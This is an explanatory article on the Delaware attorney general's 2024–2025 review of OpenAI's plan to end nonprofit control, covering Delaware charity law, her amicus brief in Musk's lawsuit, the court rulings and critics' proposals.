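# Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings and the OpenAI restructuring review, December 2024 to May 2025

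## Why a Delaware official could review OpenAI's plan

In October 2024 Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, began reviewing plans by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to end its founding nonprofit's control of its business. She disclosed the review that December in Elon Musk's federal lawsuit against OpenAI, where she filed an amicus brief, a written submission by someone who is not a party to the case. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and credited the decision to talks with her office and the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

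Jennings, a Democrat and former state prosecutor, has been Delaware's attorney general since January 2019. Voters re-elected her in 2022 and in November 2026.

OpenAI is based in San Francisco, but its nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice, which Jennings heads, describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity" in its press release *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

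### From a nonprofit laboratory to the plan of December 2024

The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., was founded in 2015. It had no shareholders and relied on gifts, which OpenAI (2024) put at $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, plus computing credits and discounts. Its legal purpose, set out in its certificate of incorporation, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

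By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that building such a system would take about $10 billion, far more than donors would give. They set up a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The subsidiary raised a little over $100 million in its first round and then $1 billion from Microsoft. Investors and employees also accepted an operating agreement that put the duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit (quoted in Frazier, 2025, *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*).

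The open letter Not for Private Gain (2025) lists further safeguards. Legal scholars, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees addressed it to Jennings and Bonta in April 2025. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary, and members with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. OpenAI also reserved governance of AGI for the nonprofit, so that Microsoft would have no right to it. Nonprofit control was more than a formality, since the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, though he returned within days.

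On 27 December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to replace this arrangement. The existing for-profit subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' financial interests. The PBC would issue ordinary shares and would, in OpenAI's words, "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would give up control and receive shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would then hire its own leadership and staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

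OpenAI's main reasons for restructuring were that investors at this scale wanted conventional equity and that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission. Fortune (2024) reported that the limits on investors' returns were also likely to change, though OpenAI's announcement did not say what would happen to them.

The plan would have freed the business from a duty that the state could enforce. The attorney general can hold the nonprofit's directors to their duty to the public. A PBC's directors balance several interests, and Not for Private Gain pointed out that only shareholders could sue over how they did so. Shareholders have a financial reason to want the balance to favour them. Jennings would have kept her authority over the nonprofit, but the nonprofit would no longer have directed the development of OpenAI's technology.

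People often described the plan as turning OpenAI's nonprofit itself into a company. Jennings's office did too. Its October 2025 press release first describes the plan, more accurately, as removing the nonprofit from oversight of the business, but shortly afterward describes it as converting the nonprofit corporation into a PBC. *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business that risks triggering Elon Musk* (Ghaffary, 2024) correctly described a conventional corporation "alongside a nonprofit arm". The distinction matters because the charity would have survived under the December plan, with a very large block of shares. The dispute was over whether it could give up control of the business at all, and what it should receive if it did.

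### The money that depended on the change

In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, a valuation also reported in Business Law Today's *CURRENT MONTH (February 2025)* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* reports that OpenAI had promised investors they could have their money back if it did not convert to a for-profit within two years.

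OpenAI described the investors' terms in an April 2025 court filing, which the letter Not for Private Gain quotes. Investors in its most recent rounds had insisted on conditions that would free them from certain funding commitments, or let them redeem their money with interest, if OpenAI failed to "simplify its capital structure". That wording concerns the unusual capped stakes and doesn't establish whether investors also needed the nonprofit to lose control. The letter's signatories complained that OpenAI had never explained how the two were connected.

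In March 2025 OpenAI completed its next funding round, a much larger one of $40 billion led by the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Goldman (2025) reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that OpenAI had to finish the restructuring by the end of the year to secure the full amount.

The charity also had a lot at stake. Business Law Today reported that OpenAI planned to value the nonprofit arm at around $30 billion. Musk's lawyer called that figure far too low.

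A lawsuit that delayed the restructuring past the end of 2025 could have cost OpenAI part of its funding even if OpenAI eventually won. This gave an official with the right to sue considerable bargaining power.

### What Delaware law allowed her to do

A company's shareholders can sue if its directors misuse its property. A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are usually too large and indefinite a group to act for themselves, so in American states the attorney general acts on their behalf. The legal scholar Evelyn Brody traces this role to the English idea of the sovereign as father of the country, which lawyers call *parens patriae*.

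The leading Delaware case is the Supreme Court of Delaware's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), which arose from a family dispute over a charity, the F.M. Kirby Foundation. In 1985 the foundation swapped its largest holding, about 1.1 million shares in Alleghany, for American Express shares that Alleghany owned. Fred Kirby chaired Alleghany and was president of the foundation's board, and all four foundation directors held large blocks of Alleghany stock. Charles Oberly, then the attorney general, joined the family's lawsuit on behalf of the public and argued that the swap was unfair to the charity.

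Oberly wanted the court to apply trust law, which almost entirely forbids trustees to do business with the trust they run. The justices refused, reasoning that a founder who endows a corporation has chosen the more flexible rules of corporate law, and that a court cannot second-guess the wisdom of a charitable board's decision if it is valid on its face.

They then set limits on that freedom. A charity exists for a limited purpose, so those who run it owe "a special duty to advance its charitable goals" and must protect its property. An action is *ultra vires*, beyond the corporation's legal powers, if it puts that property at risk or poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to the charity's purpose. If directors have a personal interest in a deal, independent directors or a court must approve it. If the deal reaches court without independent approval, the interested directors must prove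 that both the price and the bargaining were fair.

The attorney general's role follows from the same reasoning. The justices compared a charity's beneficiaries to a business's shareholders and held that the attorney general must represent them. The office "holds the power and bears the duty" of challenging in court an interested deal that no independent committee has approved and that the attorney general considers harmful to the charity. If the attorney general doesn't challenge such a deal, that effectively ratifies it on the beneficiaries' behalf.

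Oberly lost. The court found the swap fair because the foundation had to dispose of its Alleghany shares to avoid a special tax, any other buyer would probably have demanded a discount, and Alleghany had paid the market price. OpenAI's lawyers could find some support in this ruling, since OpenAI was also proposing to exchange one financial interest for another at an independently assessed value.

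The comparison is weaker on control. The Kirby Foundation held investments and gave away the profits, so, as the court observed, exchanging one portfolio for another of similar value did not substantially affect its purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit would have exchanged its authority over a leading AI company, its main means of pursuing its purpose, for shares. Not for Private Gain bases much of its legal case on this difference. It also cites a footnote in *Oberly* under which a deal that clearly threatens the charitable purpose does not bind the charity, even if disinterested directors have approved it. On that reading, a vote by OpenAI's independent directors would not have guaranteed that the plan was binding.

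*Oberly* is still good law. A decision published by the Delaware Courts (2026) cites it for the attorney general's "long-standing common law responsibility" to protect charities' beneficiaries. Jennings therefore had standing, the legal right to bring a claim, which other critics of the plan might not have had, and she could ask a judge to block a transaction. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen pointed to a harsher remedy in Delaware's corporation statute, which lets the attorney general sue to revoke the charter of a corporation that has abused its powers.

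### A power to object, without a veto

Delaware law does not seem to have required Jennings's approval for the restructuring, although news reports often stated that OpenAI needed it, and Goldman wrote that both attorneys general had to approve. The state's statute on charities that pass into for-profit hands, the Delaware Code's *Not-for-profit Healthcare Conversions*, covers only hospitals, nursing homes, health insurers and similar bodies, which must notify the attorney general at least 180 days before a deal closes. It therefore did not apply to OpenAI. A hospital with a similar plan would probably have had to give notice, because the statute counts a transfer of control over a material part of a charity's operations as a conversion.

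Even a hospital is required only to notify the attorney general under that provision, not to obtain consent. The notice period gives the attorney general time to review a transaction and, if appropriate, take action, according to the summary of a 2018 amendment in Plural Policy's *An Act To Amend Title 29 Of The Delaware Code* (2018). Massachusetts goes further by requiring any public charity to notify its attorney general at least thirty days before it disposes of substantially all its assets in a way that materially changes its activities, according to the text collected in the Urban Institute's *Notice, Oversight or Filing of Hospital Conversions*. For charities outside health care, the Delaware statute simply leaves intact the attorney general's common-law authority to protect charitable assets, including by seeking an injunction.

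The statute and *Oberly* suggest that the attorney general can object to a plan like OpenAI's in court, but neither gives the office a veto. Jennings ended her review in October 2025 with a "Statement of No Objection", a title consistent with that reading. In practice, a promise not to object was worth nearly as much as a formal approval, because investors had reason to want her position settled before a closing and OpenAI could not easily withstand a long lawsuit.

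Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, specialists in nonprofit law at UCLA, argued in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025) that a nonprofit's board cannot redirect its assets to new purposes on its own. The attorney general takes part in the process, and a state court typically has to approve the change. The court first decides whether the old purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and then whether the new one is as close to it as possible. Chan Loui and Horwitz thought OpenAI would struggle to meet either test, because investors' dislike of nonprofit constraints does not make it impracticable to protect humanity, and grants for health care and education have little to do with AGI.

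However, their account describes nonprofit law in general, and Delaware has a reputation for being more permissive. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Where should you incorporate your foundation?*, a guide for donors, says that the board of a Delaware nonprofit can generally change the organisation's activities and even its ultimate purposes. If that is right, OpenAI might not have needed to go to court, and Jennings would have had to start any case herself.

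It was also uncertain how hard a Delaware attorney general would press. Axios noted that observers regard the state as "fairly hands off" with both companies and nonprofits. Frazier argues more broadly that state attorneys general no longer have the resources or political will to hold large corporations to account. Oberly had similarly argued to the Supreme Court of Delaware decades earlier that beneficiaries should not have to depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court answered that Delaware law still places the burden on the attorney general.

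### The letter of October 2024

Jennings's office dates the start of its review to 9 October 2024, more than two months before OpenAI published its plan. In October, she wrote to OpenAI's lawyers in response to news reports that it might convert to a for-profit. If the reports were true, she wrote, her office should have the chance to review the terms of any transaction "prior to its consummation". She explained that OpenAI's beneficiaries had an interest in seeing that "charitable assets are not transferred to private interests without due consideration", according to Axios, which obtained the letter.

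No statute required OpenAI to give Jennings advance notice, and it is much harder for a court to unwind a completed deal, with new shareholders and billions of dollars already spent, than to stop one beforehand. Jennings asked by letter to see the terms first, which is roughly what the health-care statute would have entitled her to if it had applied.

OpenAI did not dispute her right to ask. A representative told Axios that the company looked forward to continuing discussions with her office and answering its questions. Bret Taylor, who chaired the nonprofit's board, said that any restructuring would ensure that the nonprofit "continues to exist and thrive" and received full value for its stake in the for-profit, but he did not promise that it would stay in control.

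## The brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Jennings was not a party to Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, but at the end of December 2024 she told the federal judge in the case about her review. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, had filed the suit in Oakland, California, that August. He alleged that Altman and others had taken his donations for a charity and then used them to build a business. By November the complaint contained 26 claims and had two more plaintiffs, former OpenAI board member Shivon Zilis and xAI, the competing company Musk started in 2023.

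On 29 November the plaintiffs asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops conduct until after a trial. In *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, Musk and Zilis (2024) asked her to bar any step "furthering the conversion of OpenAI, Inc. to a for-profit enterprise" and any transfer of its material assets. Their three other requests concerned OpenAI's alleged pressure on investors not to fund competitors, its overlapping board memberships with Microsoft, and its dealings with companies in which the defendants had a financial interest.

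Musk based the request about conversion on his donations, which he said he had made on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit, own the technology it developed and work openly on safe AI. He argued that by accepting the money, OpenAI had entered into either a contract or a charitable trust, which obliges whoever holds property to use it for a charitable purpose. His main precedent was a California case about a $1 million gift to UCLA's medical school, in which an appeal court held that the donor could sue over the university's failure to respect the gift's conditions.

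Musk wanted the order before trial because undoing a completed conversion would be "grievously costly, complex, and burdensome". The same difficulty had given Jennings good reason to ask OpenAI for the terms in advance.

### What Jennings told the judge

Before granting an injunction, a federal judge considers the plaintiff's chance of winning, the risk of irreparable harm, the effect on each side, and the public interest. Gonzalez Rogers might therefore have to decide whether blocking the restructuring would benefit the public, a question much like the one Jennings was examining. Neither side was well placed to speak for the public, since Musk owned a competitor and OpenAI was defending its own plan. In Bloomberg Law, Chan Loui and Horwitz interpreted Jennings as warning that the parties' filings had paid too little attention to the public interest.

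Musk had also brought Jennings's office into the argument himself. His lawyers, in a passage that OpenAI (2026) quoted in a later filing, pointed out that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had not approved the plan and might never do so. Because they had not approved it, he argued, the judge should step in. A judge considering that argument would want to know what Delaware was doing.

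Reuters' *Musk asks state AGs to auction OpenAI stake in nonprofit restructuring* dates Jennings's brief to 29 December 2024. Some accounts place it in January 2025, probably because much of the press coverage came then. Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* appeared on 2 January 2025, so she must have filed the brief by then.

Jennings filed the brief with the judge's permission. She wrote that she was reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plan on the public's behalf, was in "ongoing dialogue" with the company and had not reached any conclusions. She took "no position on the propriety of a preliminary injunction", which Musk had requested.

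Jennings said she was reviewing whether the plan would impair the charitable purpose of OpenAI's assets, and whether the new for-profit would keep to that purpose if the nonprofit remained affiliated with it. She was also reviewing whether the directors were meeting their fiduciary duties to act for the organisation and not for personal gain. If it applied, she would use Delaware's "entire fairness" test, the *Oberly* standard for deals in which directors have a personal interest. She did not list continued nonprofit control as a requirement.

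Jennings wrote that if the plan failed her review, she would ask OpenAI to change the terms or, if necessary, seek an injunction herself. She said Delaware "will not hesitate to take appropriate action to protect the public interest". She also said that blocking the deal, like allowing it, could have "multiple and profound impacts on the public", and described her office as "well-positioned" to judge what would best serve the charity's beneficiaries. She didn't oppose Musk's motion, but she gave the judge a reason to leave the matter to Delaware.

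Some later coverage made the brief sound more hostile to OpenAI than it was. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* reported that Jennings and Bonta "filed court papers challenging the proposed business structure", though not in order to stop it. That is wrong about both of them, at least in Musk's case. Jennings had expressly reached no conclusion about the plan. Bonta's filing was a motion to dismiss, according to a list of the papers published by Law360. He wanted to get out of the case, in which Musk had named him as a defendant after failing to get him to join as a plaintiff.

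### Encode's case for an injunction

Encode is a youth-led nonprofit that campaigns for safe AI. Its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024), filed on 27 December, supported only the part of Musk's motion that concerned the restructuring. The plaintiffs consented to the filing, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not.

Encode argued that if OpenAI was right that its technology could transform society, the public had a strong interest in keeping a charity in charge of it. Encode said a PBC would be no substitute because, under Delaware's statute, a PBC's directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit.

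Encode also expected particular safeguards to disappear. OpenAI had promised in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Encode doubted that a company with investors to satisfy could lawfully do this for another company. It also quoted an October 2022 message in which Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety", a power that a nonprofit merely holding shares in a PBC would not have.

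Jennings and Encode both relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*. Jennings took from it the standard for her review, which she had not finished, while Encode used it to argue that OpenAI's directors had a duty to humanity that the plan would end.

Jennings and Encode also differed about price. Jennings's fairness test implies that a deal could be acceptable if the nonprofit received enough for what it gave up. Encode argued that control over the development of AGI was a charitable asset that the nonprofit shouldn't sell for any sum. OpenAI had warned its investors that it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI, so Encode asked what payment could be adequate. This argument depends on taking OpenAI's most dramatic predictions literally, which Encode said it was doing.

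### Whether Delaware's review made an injunction less necessary

Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, thought the brief would hurt Musk. In a blog post quoted by Reuters, he wrote that Delaware's statement that it was watching closely "should definitely undercut a judge's willingness to enjoin a transaction" of this kind. An injunction before trial is an emergency measure, and the need for one looks less urgent if the responsible official is already examining the deal and has promised to sue if necessary.

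OpenAI made a similar argument in April 2026, when it told the court that the remedies Musk was then seeking would displace the attorneys general's supervision of the nonprofit.

The Financial Times, in an article republished by the NZ Herald, reported that people around Musk read the brief as a rebuke and feared that Delaware would rush the restructuring through. They distrusted the state because a Delaware judge had rejected Musk's $56 billion Tesla pay package in December, although that ruling did not come from Jennings's office.

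Musk's formal response, filed in early January, was more polite but still critical. *Musk Says Delaware’s Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (Mealey's, 2025) summarises it as welcoming the investigation while complaining that the state had already failed as a regulator and could not protect the plaintiffs. His lawyers wrote that Delaware's handling of the matter "does not inspire confidence". That same month they asked Jennings and Bonta to arrange an auction of the charity's stake, so Musk did not entirely reject the attorneys general's role.

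The complaint about lateness is only partly convincing. Jennings began her review seven weeks before Musk asked for an injunction. But OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and much of Musk's case concerned events since then.

Musk had a stronger argument about the limits of Jennings's role. His lawyers argued that Delaware could not represent him, Zilis or xAI, did not regulate Microsoft, and had no special competence in federal law. Jennings acted for the charity's beneficiaries and had no reason to pursue xAI's complaints about competition. Law360's *United States Weighs In As Musk Responds To Delaware’s Interest* (2025) reports that the federal government did comment on that part of the case, in a statement filed on 10 January about the antitrust laws and a related California statute.

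These limits mattered less for Musk's request to stop the conversion. He made that request partly on the public's behalf, and Jennings had a much clearer right to act for the public. Luís Calderón Gómez, a tax law specialist at Cardozo Law School, had told Fortune (2024) that donors have little recourse to sue a charity later.

### The order of 4 March 2025

At a hearing on 4 February, Gonzalez Rogers indicated that she would probably deny the injunction, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*. Six days later, on behalf of a group of buyers, Musk offered about $97.4 billion for all of OpenAI's assets. OpenAI argued that the offer contradicted his claim that the assets must never be transferred.

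Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused all four requests on 4 March. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) dismisses the evidence of pressure on investors as thin because it consisted largely of news articles. She found that the plaintiffs lacked standing to bring the claims about overlapping boards and alleged self-dealing. Musk and Zilis might have been able to bring the self-dealing claim with the California attorney general's permission, but they did not have it, and OpenAI told the court in April that he had refused (*Statement of Recent Decision*, 2025).

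She took the request about conversion more seriously. Nobody disputed that Musk had given more than $44 million, but no contract or gift agreement set out conditions, so he relied on emails. In 2015 Altman had described plans for a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk had answered "Agree on all". In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to remaining a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. OpenAI produced evidence suggesting that Musk himself had considered turning it into a for-profit.

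Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's claim that there was no evidence of a commitment to Musk. She said the emails were "highly suggestive" but not enough for an injunction, and she called Musk's chance of winning a "toss-up".

Federal courts in California can let a strong showing on one part of the injunction test make up for a weaker showing on another. That did not help Musk, because the judge treated the other parts as dependent on whether a trust existed. If a trust existed, she wrote, preventing a breach would be in the public interest. The balance between the parties would also "certainly tip" towards the plaintiffs, since Altman and Brockman, another co-founder, had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves.

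The judge then offered an early trial, in the autumn of 2025, on the conversion claim and possibly the related contract claims, citing the public interest and the potential for harm "if a conversion contrary to law occurred". The full case was unlikely to be ready until 2027 or 2028.

The order doesn't mention Jennings's review, her brief, or Encode's brief, although Gonzalez Rogers had accepted both briefs. There is therefore no sign that Jennings's brief had the effect Jones predicted. The forum post *Ex OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied* reports that Gonzalez Rogers later refused a brief from former OpenAI employees because it made factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues.

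### A message to the attorneys general?

Some commentators thought Gonzalez Rogers was inviting Jennings and Bonta to act. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, argued that the judge doubted Musk's standing but made a point of showing that his complaint had merit. The attorneys general certainly had standing, so in Lovely's view the ruling "substantially increases pressure" on them. In a podcast interview, Rose Chan Loui described the judge as sympathetic and possibly signaling to the attorneys general.

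A pseudonymous author on the Effective Altruism Forum, who is not a lawyer, objected that this misread the order. The author argued that the request failed because the judge was unsure whether Musk's emails had created a trust, not because he lacked standing. She had to discuss the public interest because it is part of the test for an injunction, but what she wrote about it applied only if the emails had created a trust.

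The text of the order mostly supports this objection. In a footnote, Gonzalez Rogers found Musk's standing "sufficient" for the purposes of the motion, following a modern trend towards letting donors enforce charitable trusts. She discussed an attorney general's right to sue only in connection with California's self-dealing statute and never mentioned Delaware's attorney general, contrary to Lovely's claim that she "repeatedly emphasized" the attorneys general's standing to challenge the conversion.

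The forum author conceded that one passage was harder to explain away, in which Gonzalez Rogers wrote, without any condition, that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit causes irreparable harm. Her offer of an early trial also shows that she thought the question was serious.

Musk's request failed because it was uncertain whether OpenAI had made a commitment to him. That uncertainty did not affect Jennings in the same way, because she could rely on the purpose in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and on the directors' duties under *Oberly*, whatever Musk and Altman had written to each other.

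The order also tightened OpenAI's schedule, because a trial that autumn would have left little time before its year-end funding deadline. Michael Dorff, who directs a law and business institute at UCLA, told Lovely that the pending trial was "a pretty big impediment" to moving quickly.

### The ruling of May 2025 and the trial

On 1 May 2025, four days before OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk could not sue on the nonprofit's behalf. According to OpenAI, she dismissed his claims that directors had breached their fiduciary duties to the nonprofit. Musk could still sue over his own donations, but among the plan's outside critics and reviewers, only the attorneys general still had a clear right to act for the nonprofit.

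Musk's claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment went to trial in spring 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that an advisory jury found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late, and that Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

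## How the review was carried out

Jennings's office examined OpenAI's plan in private while Musk's lawsuit went through federal court. No Delaware statute set stages or deadlines for the review. Most of the public evidence about its first months comes from later statements and from people trying to influence the outcome.

### The three questions

When Jennings ended the review in October 2025, she said three concerns had guided it from the start. The Delaware Department of Justice listed them as whether the safety mission would come before the PBC's financial interests, whether the nonprofit would keep control of the PBC, and whether the nonprofit would get fair treatment in money and in access to OpenAI's technology.

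She gave this account a year after the review began, when OpenAI had already made commitments on all three points. Her earlier statements only partly match it. Her October 2024 letter was about charitable assets passing to private owners. In her December brief, she asked whether the for-profit would keep to the charitable purpose and whether the deal was fair, which roughly covers the first and third questions. But she left open whether the nonprofit would remain affiliated with the new company, so nonprofit control was almost certainly not yet a settled condition for her.

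Jennings also did not always list the same aims afterwards. In an interview for Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* (2025), she named two aims, that the original mission continue and that the charity have enough capital to fulfil it. She may have considered control part of the first aim. She may also have pressed for control privately from the beginning, since a negotiator has good reason not to announce her conditions. Neither the brief nor the letter, as Axios reported it, confirms this.

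### Who did the work

Owen Lefkon, Delaware's director of fraud and consumer protection, represented the state in talks with OpenAI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Jennings hired lawyers from Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and financial analysts from the investment bank Moelis & Company to support him. Her spokesperson, Mat Marshall, told the newspaper that the state rarely intervenes in this way and that such cases usually involve nonprofit hospitals. The outside help partly answers doubts about whether a state office would have the resources to take on a company of OpenAI's size.

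California ran its own review. On 6 December 2024 Christopher Lamerdin, a deputy to California Attorney General Rob Bonta, wrote to OpenAI asking about its restructuring plan, the value of its assets and how it intended to transfer them out of the nonprofit. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) reports that he wanted an answer by 8 January. Lamerdin cited OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which irrevocably dedicate its assets to its charitable purpose.

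Jennings's office says it coordinated with Bonta's, but not how they divided the work. The two states could have disagreed about whose law applied. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a corporation is registered normally governs its directors' duties, which would favour Delaware. A group of California nonprofits argued in April that the doctrine did not apply to OpenAI. In a letter to Bonta dated 15 May, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers declined to argue the point, saying there was little use in doing so while OpenAI was cooperating with both offices. OpenAI therefore had to satisfy both attorneys general, either of whom might sue.

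The plan was also unfinished when Jennings and Bonta were negotiating over it in the spring. OpenAI could still change it, so they had no final terms to accept or oppose. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) dates OpenAI's notice of the transaction to 10 and 13 October 2025, about five months after the decision to keep nonprofit control.

### Musk's request for an auction and his bid

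On 7 January 2025 Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, asked both attorneys general to make OpenAI put a major stake in its business up for competitive bidding. He argued that bidding would establish the fair market value of the charity's assets. Reuters reported that OpenAI accused Musk of "lawfare". OpenAI had already said that independent financial advisers would determine the value.

There was a reasonable case for an auction, because outside offers would have provided a check on any valuation commissioned by OpenAI's leaders, who wanted the restructuring to succeed. But holding an auction would have meant assuming that the charity should sell, which Jennings had not decided. The highest bidder might well have been a competitor with no duty to OpenAI's mission.

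On 10 February, Musk's group submitted a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit to OpenAI's board (Clark and Metz, 2025, *Altman says ‘no thank you’ to reported Musk bid for OpenAI*). Altman rebuffed it the same day, and the board formally and unanimously rejected it on 14 February (Ghaffary and Metz, 2025, *‘OpenAI is not for sale’*).

OpenAI's lawyers later told Bonta that the bid was a pretext for disrupting the company's fundraising. Musk's lawyer said Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if the nonprofit structure stayed as it was. The bid may have been tactical, but it gave the attorneys general a figure more than three times the $30 billion at which OpenAI reportedly planned to value the nonprofit's stake. The board refused to sell, so nobody found out whether Musk's group would have paid.

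The bid may also have given OpenAI its own reason to strengthen the nonprofit. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) cites a 17 February Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special powers over the PBC's board, possibly to fend off an unwanted takeover.

### Why a share of the value does not settle control

If the nonprofit had received, for example, PBC shares worth $97.4 billion, the amount of Musk's bid, it would have owned about 62% of the company at OpenAI's October 2024 valuation of $157 billion. At the $300 billion valuation that OpenAI reported by April 2025, it would have owned about 32%. With one vote per share, it could have chosen the whole board in the first case, but the other shareholders could have outvoted it in the second. Its percentage would also have fallen whenever the PBC sold new shares to other investors.

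The nonprofit's voting power does not have to match its share of the company's value, however. It could hold 62% of the company and have no say over the directors if its shares carried no votes, or hold 1% and appoint every director if the PBC's charter allowed it. OpenAI's existing structure was closer to the second arrangement. The nonprofit's board controlled the entire business, although press reports from 2023 put the nonprofit's equity at about 2%, plus the right to all profits above investors' caps.

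These percentages show why Jennings had to consider price and control separately. An appraiser could find that the nonprofit had received full value for its stake without determining who would run the company. The percentages don't show whether Musk offered a fair price, because his bid was for the nonprofit, while the valuations covered the whole business.

### California refuses to join Musk

Musk and Zilis also asked California for permission to sue as "relators", private people who bring a case in the state's name. Bonta's office refused on 14 April 2025. Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, wrote that their request did not serve the public interest of Californians. According to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025), she added that a relator generally has no personal stake in the outcome, whereas Musk appeared to want the charitable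 assets "for his own use".

Musk's lawyer replied the next day that the office had misunderstood the bid, according to Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025) reports that Noble told Musk's side in June that the law provided no basis for reconsidering the decision.

Noble based the refusal on Musk's unsuitability to represent the public and did not approve OpenAI's plan, which Bonta continued to review. The refusal showed that Bonta would not let a competitor act for the charity's beneficiaries, and it left other critics with little choice but to persuade the attorneys general.

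### What other critics asked for

Starting in January 2024, Public Citizen wrote to Bonta four times before sending a letter to both attorneys general on 17 December. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, from September 2025, restates its position that the nonprofit had come to approve whatever the business decided, so the attorneys general should dissolve it and give the value of its assets to independent charities.

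Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, pointed to Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and gave two foundations more than $3 billion in stock. In October 2024 he estimated that control of OpenAI was by itself worth at least $30 billion. OpenAI reportedly planned to credit the nonprofit with about that much for its entire stake.

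On 9 April, a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations sent Bonta the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which also accused OpenAI of letting charitable assets go to private profit. The coalition asked him to stop the restructuring, have the assets properly valued and distribute them to charities independent of OpenAI.

The open letter Not for Private Gain, published later that month, argued instead for keeping the nonprofit in charge. Its signatories included ten former OpenAI employees and three Nobel laureates. One of the laureates, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, told the Associated Press that he was glad to see an effort to hold OpenAI to its mission "that does not involve Elon Musk".

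The signatories argued that no price could make up for the loss of control. A charity must use its property for its own purpose, and other good works are no substitute. The nonprofit already had authority over a leading AI developer, and the signatories thought no amount of money could now buy it comparable influence. OpenAI did not even propose to spend the money on influencing AGI. The signatories compared the plan to a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pursue other charitable work.

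The claim about what money can buy is the most open to dispute. The signatories accepted that money could in principle buy some influence over AGI, and a charity with tens of billions of dollars could pay for a great deal of safety research. But the charity could not order OpenAI to delay a dangerous model, as the existing nonprofit board could.

They also argued that even if control had a price, the nonprofit might receive nothing for it. The shares in the December plan were to replace the nonprofit's existing economic interest, and OpenAI had not mentioned any additional payment for control.

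The letter included thirteen questions for Jennings and Bonta to ask OpenAI. Several were about conflicts of interest, such as whether any director would receive equity in the PBC and whether the board had approved a funding round that depended on the restructuring. The answers could have mattered in a Delaware court, because under *Oberly* directors with a personal interest may have to prove that a deal is fair. The signatories also wanted Jennings and Bonta to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision, and to make sure the board had its own staff and budget.

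Public Citizen and the open letter's signatories opposed the December plan, but Jennings could not have satisfied both. Public Citizen considered the nonprofit's board powerless and wanted the nonprofit dissolved, which would have ended the control that the signatories most wanted to protect.

### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI told the Associated Press in April that any change would serve the broader public. It said its public benefit corporation would resemble those of other AI companies, such as Anthropic and xAI, except that OpenAI would also keep a nonprofit arm whose resources would grow with the business. That response, as reported in the Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion*, did not address the argument about control.

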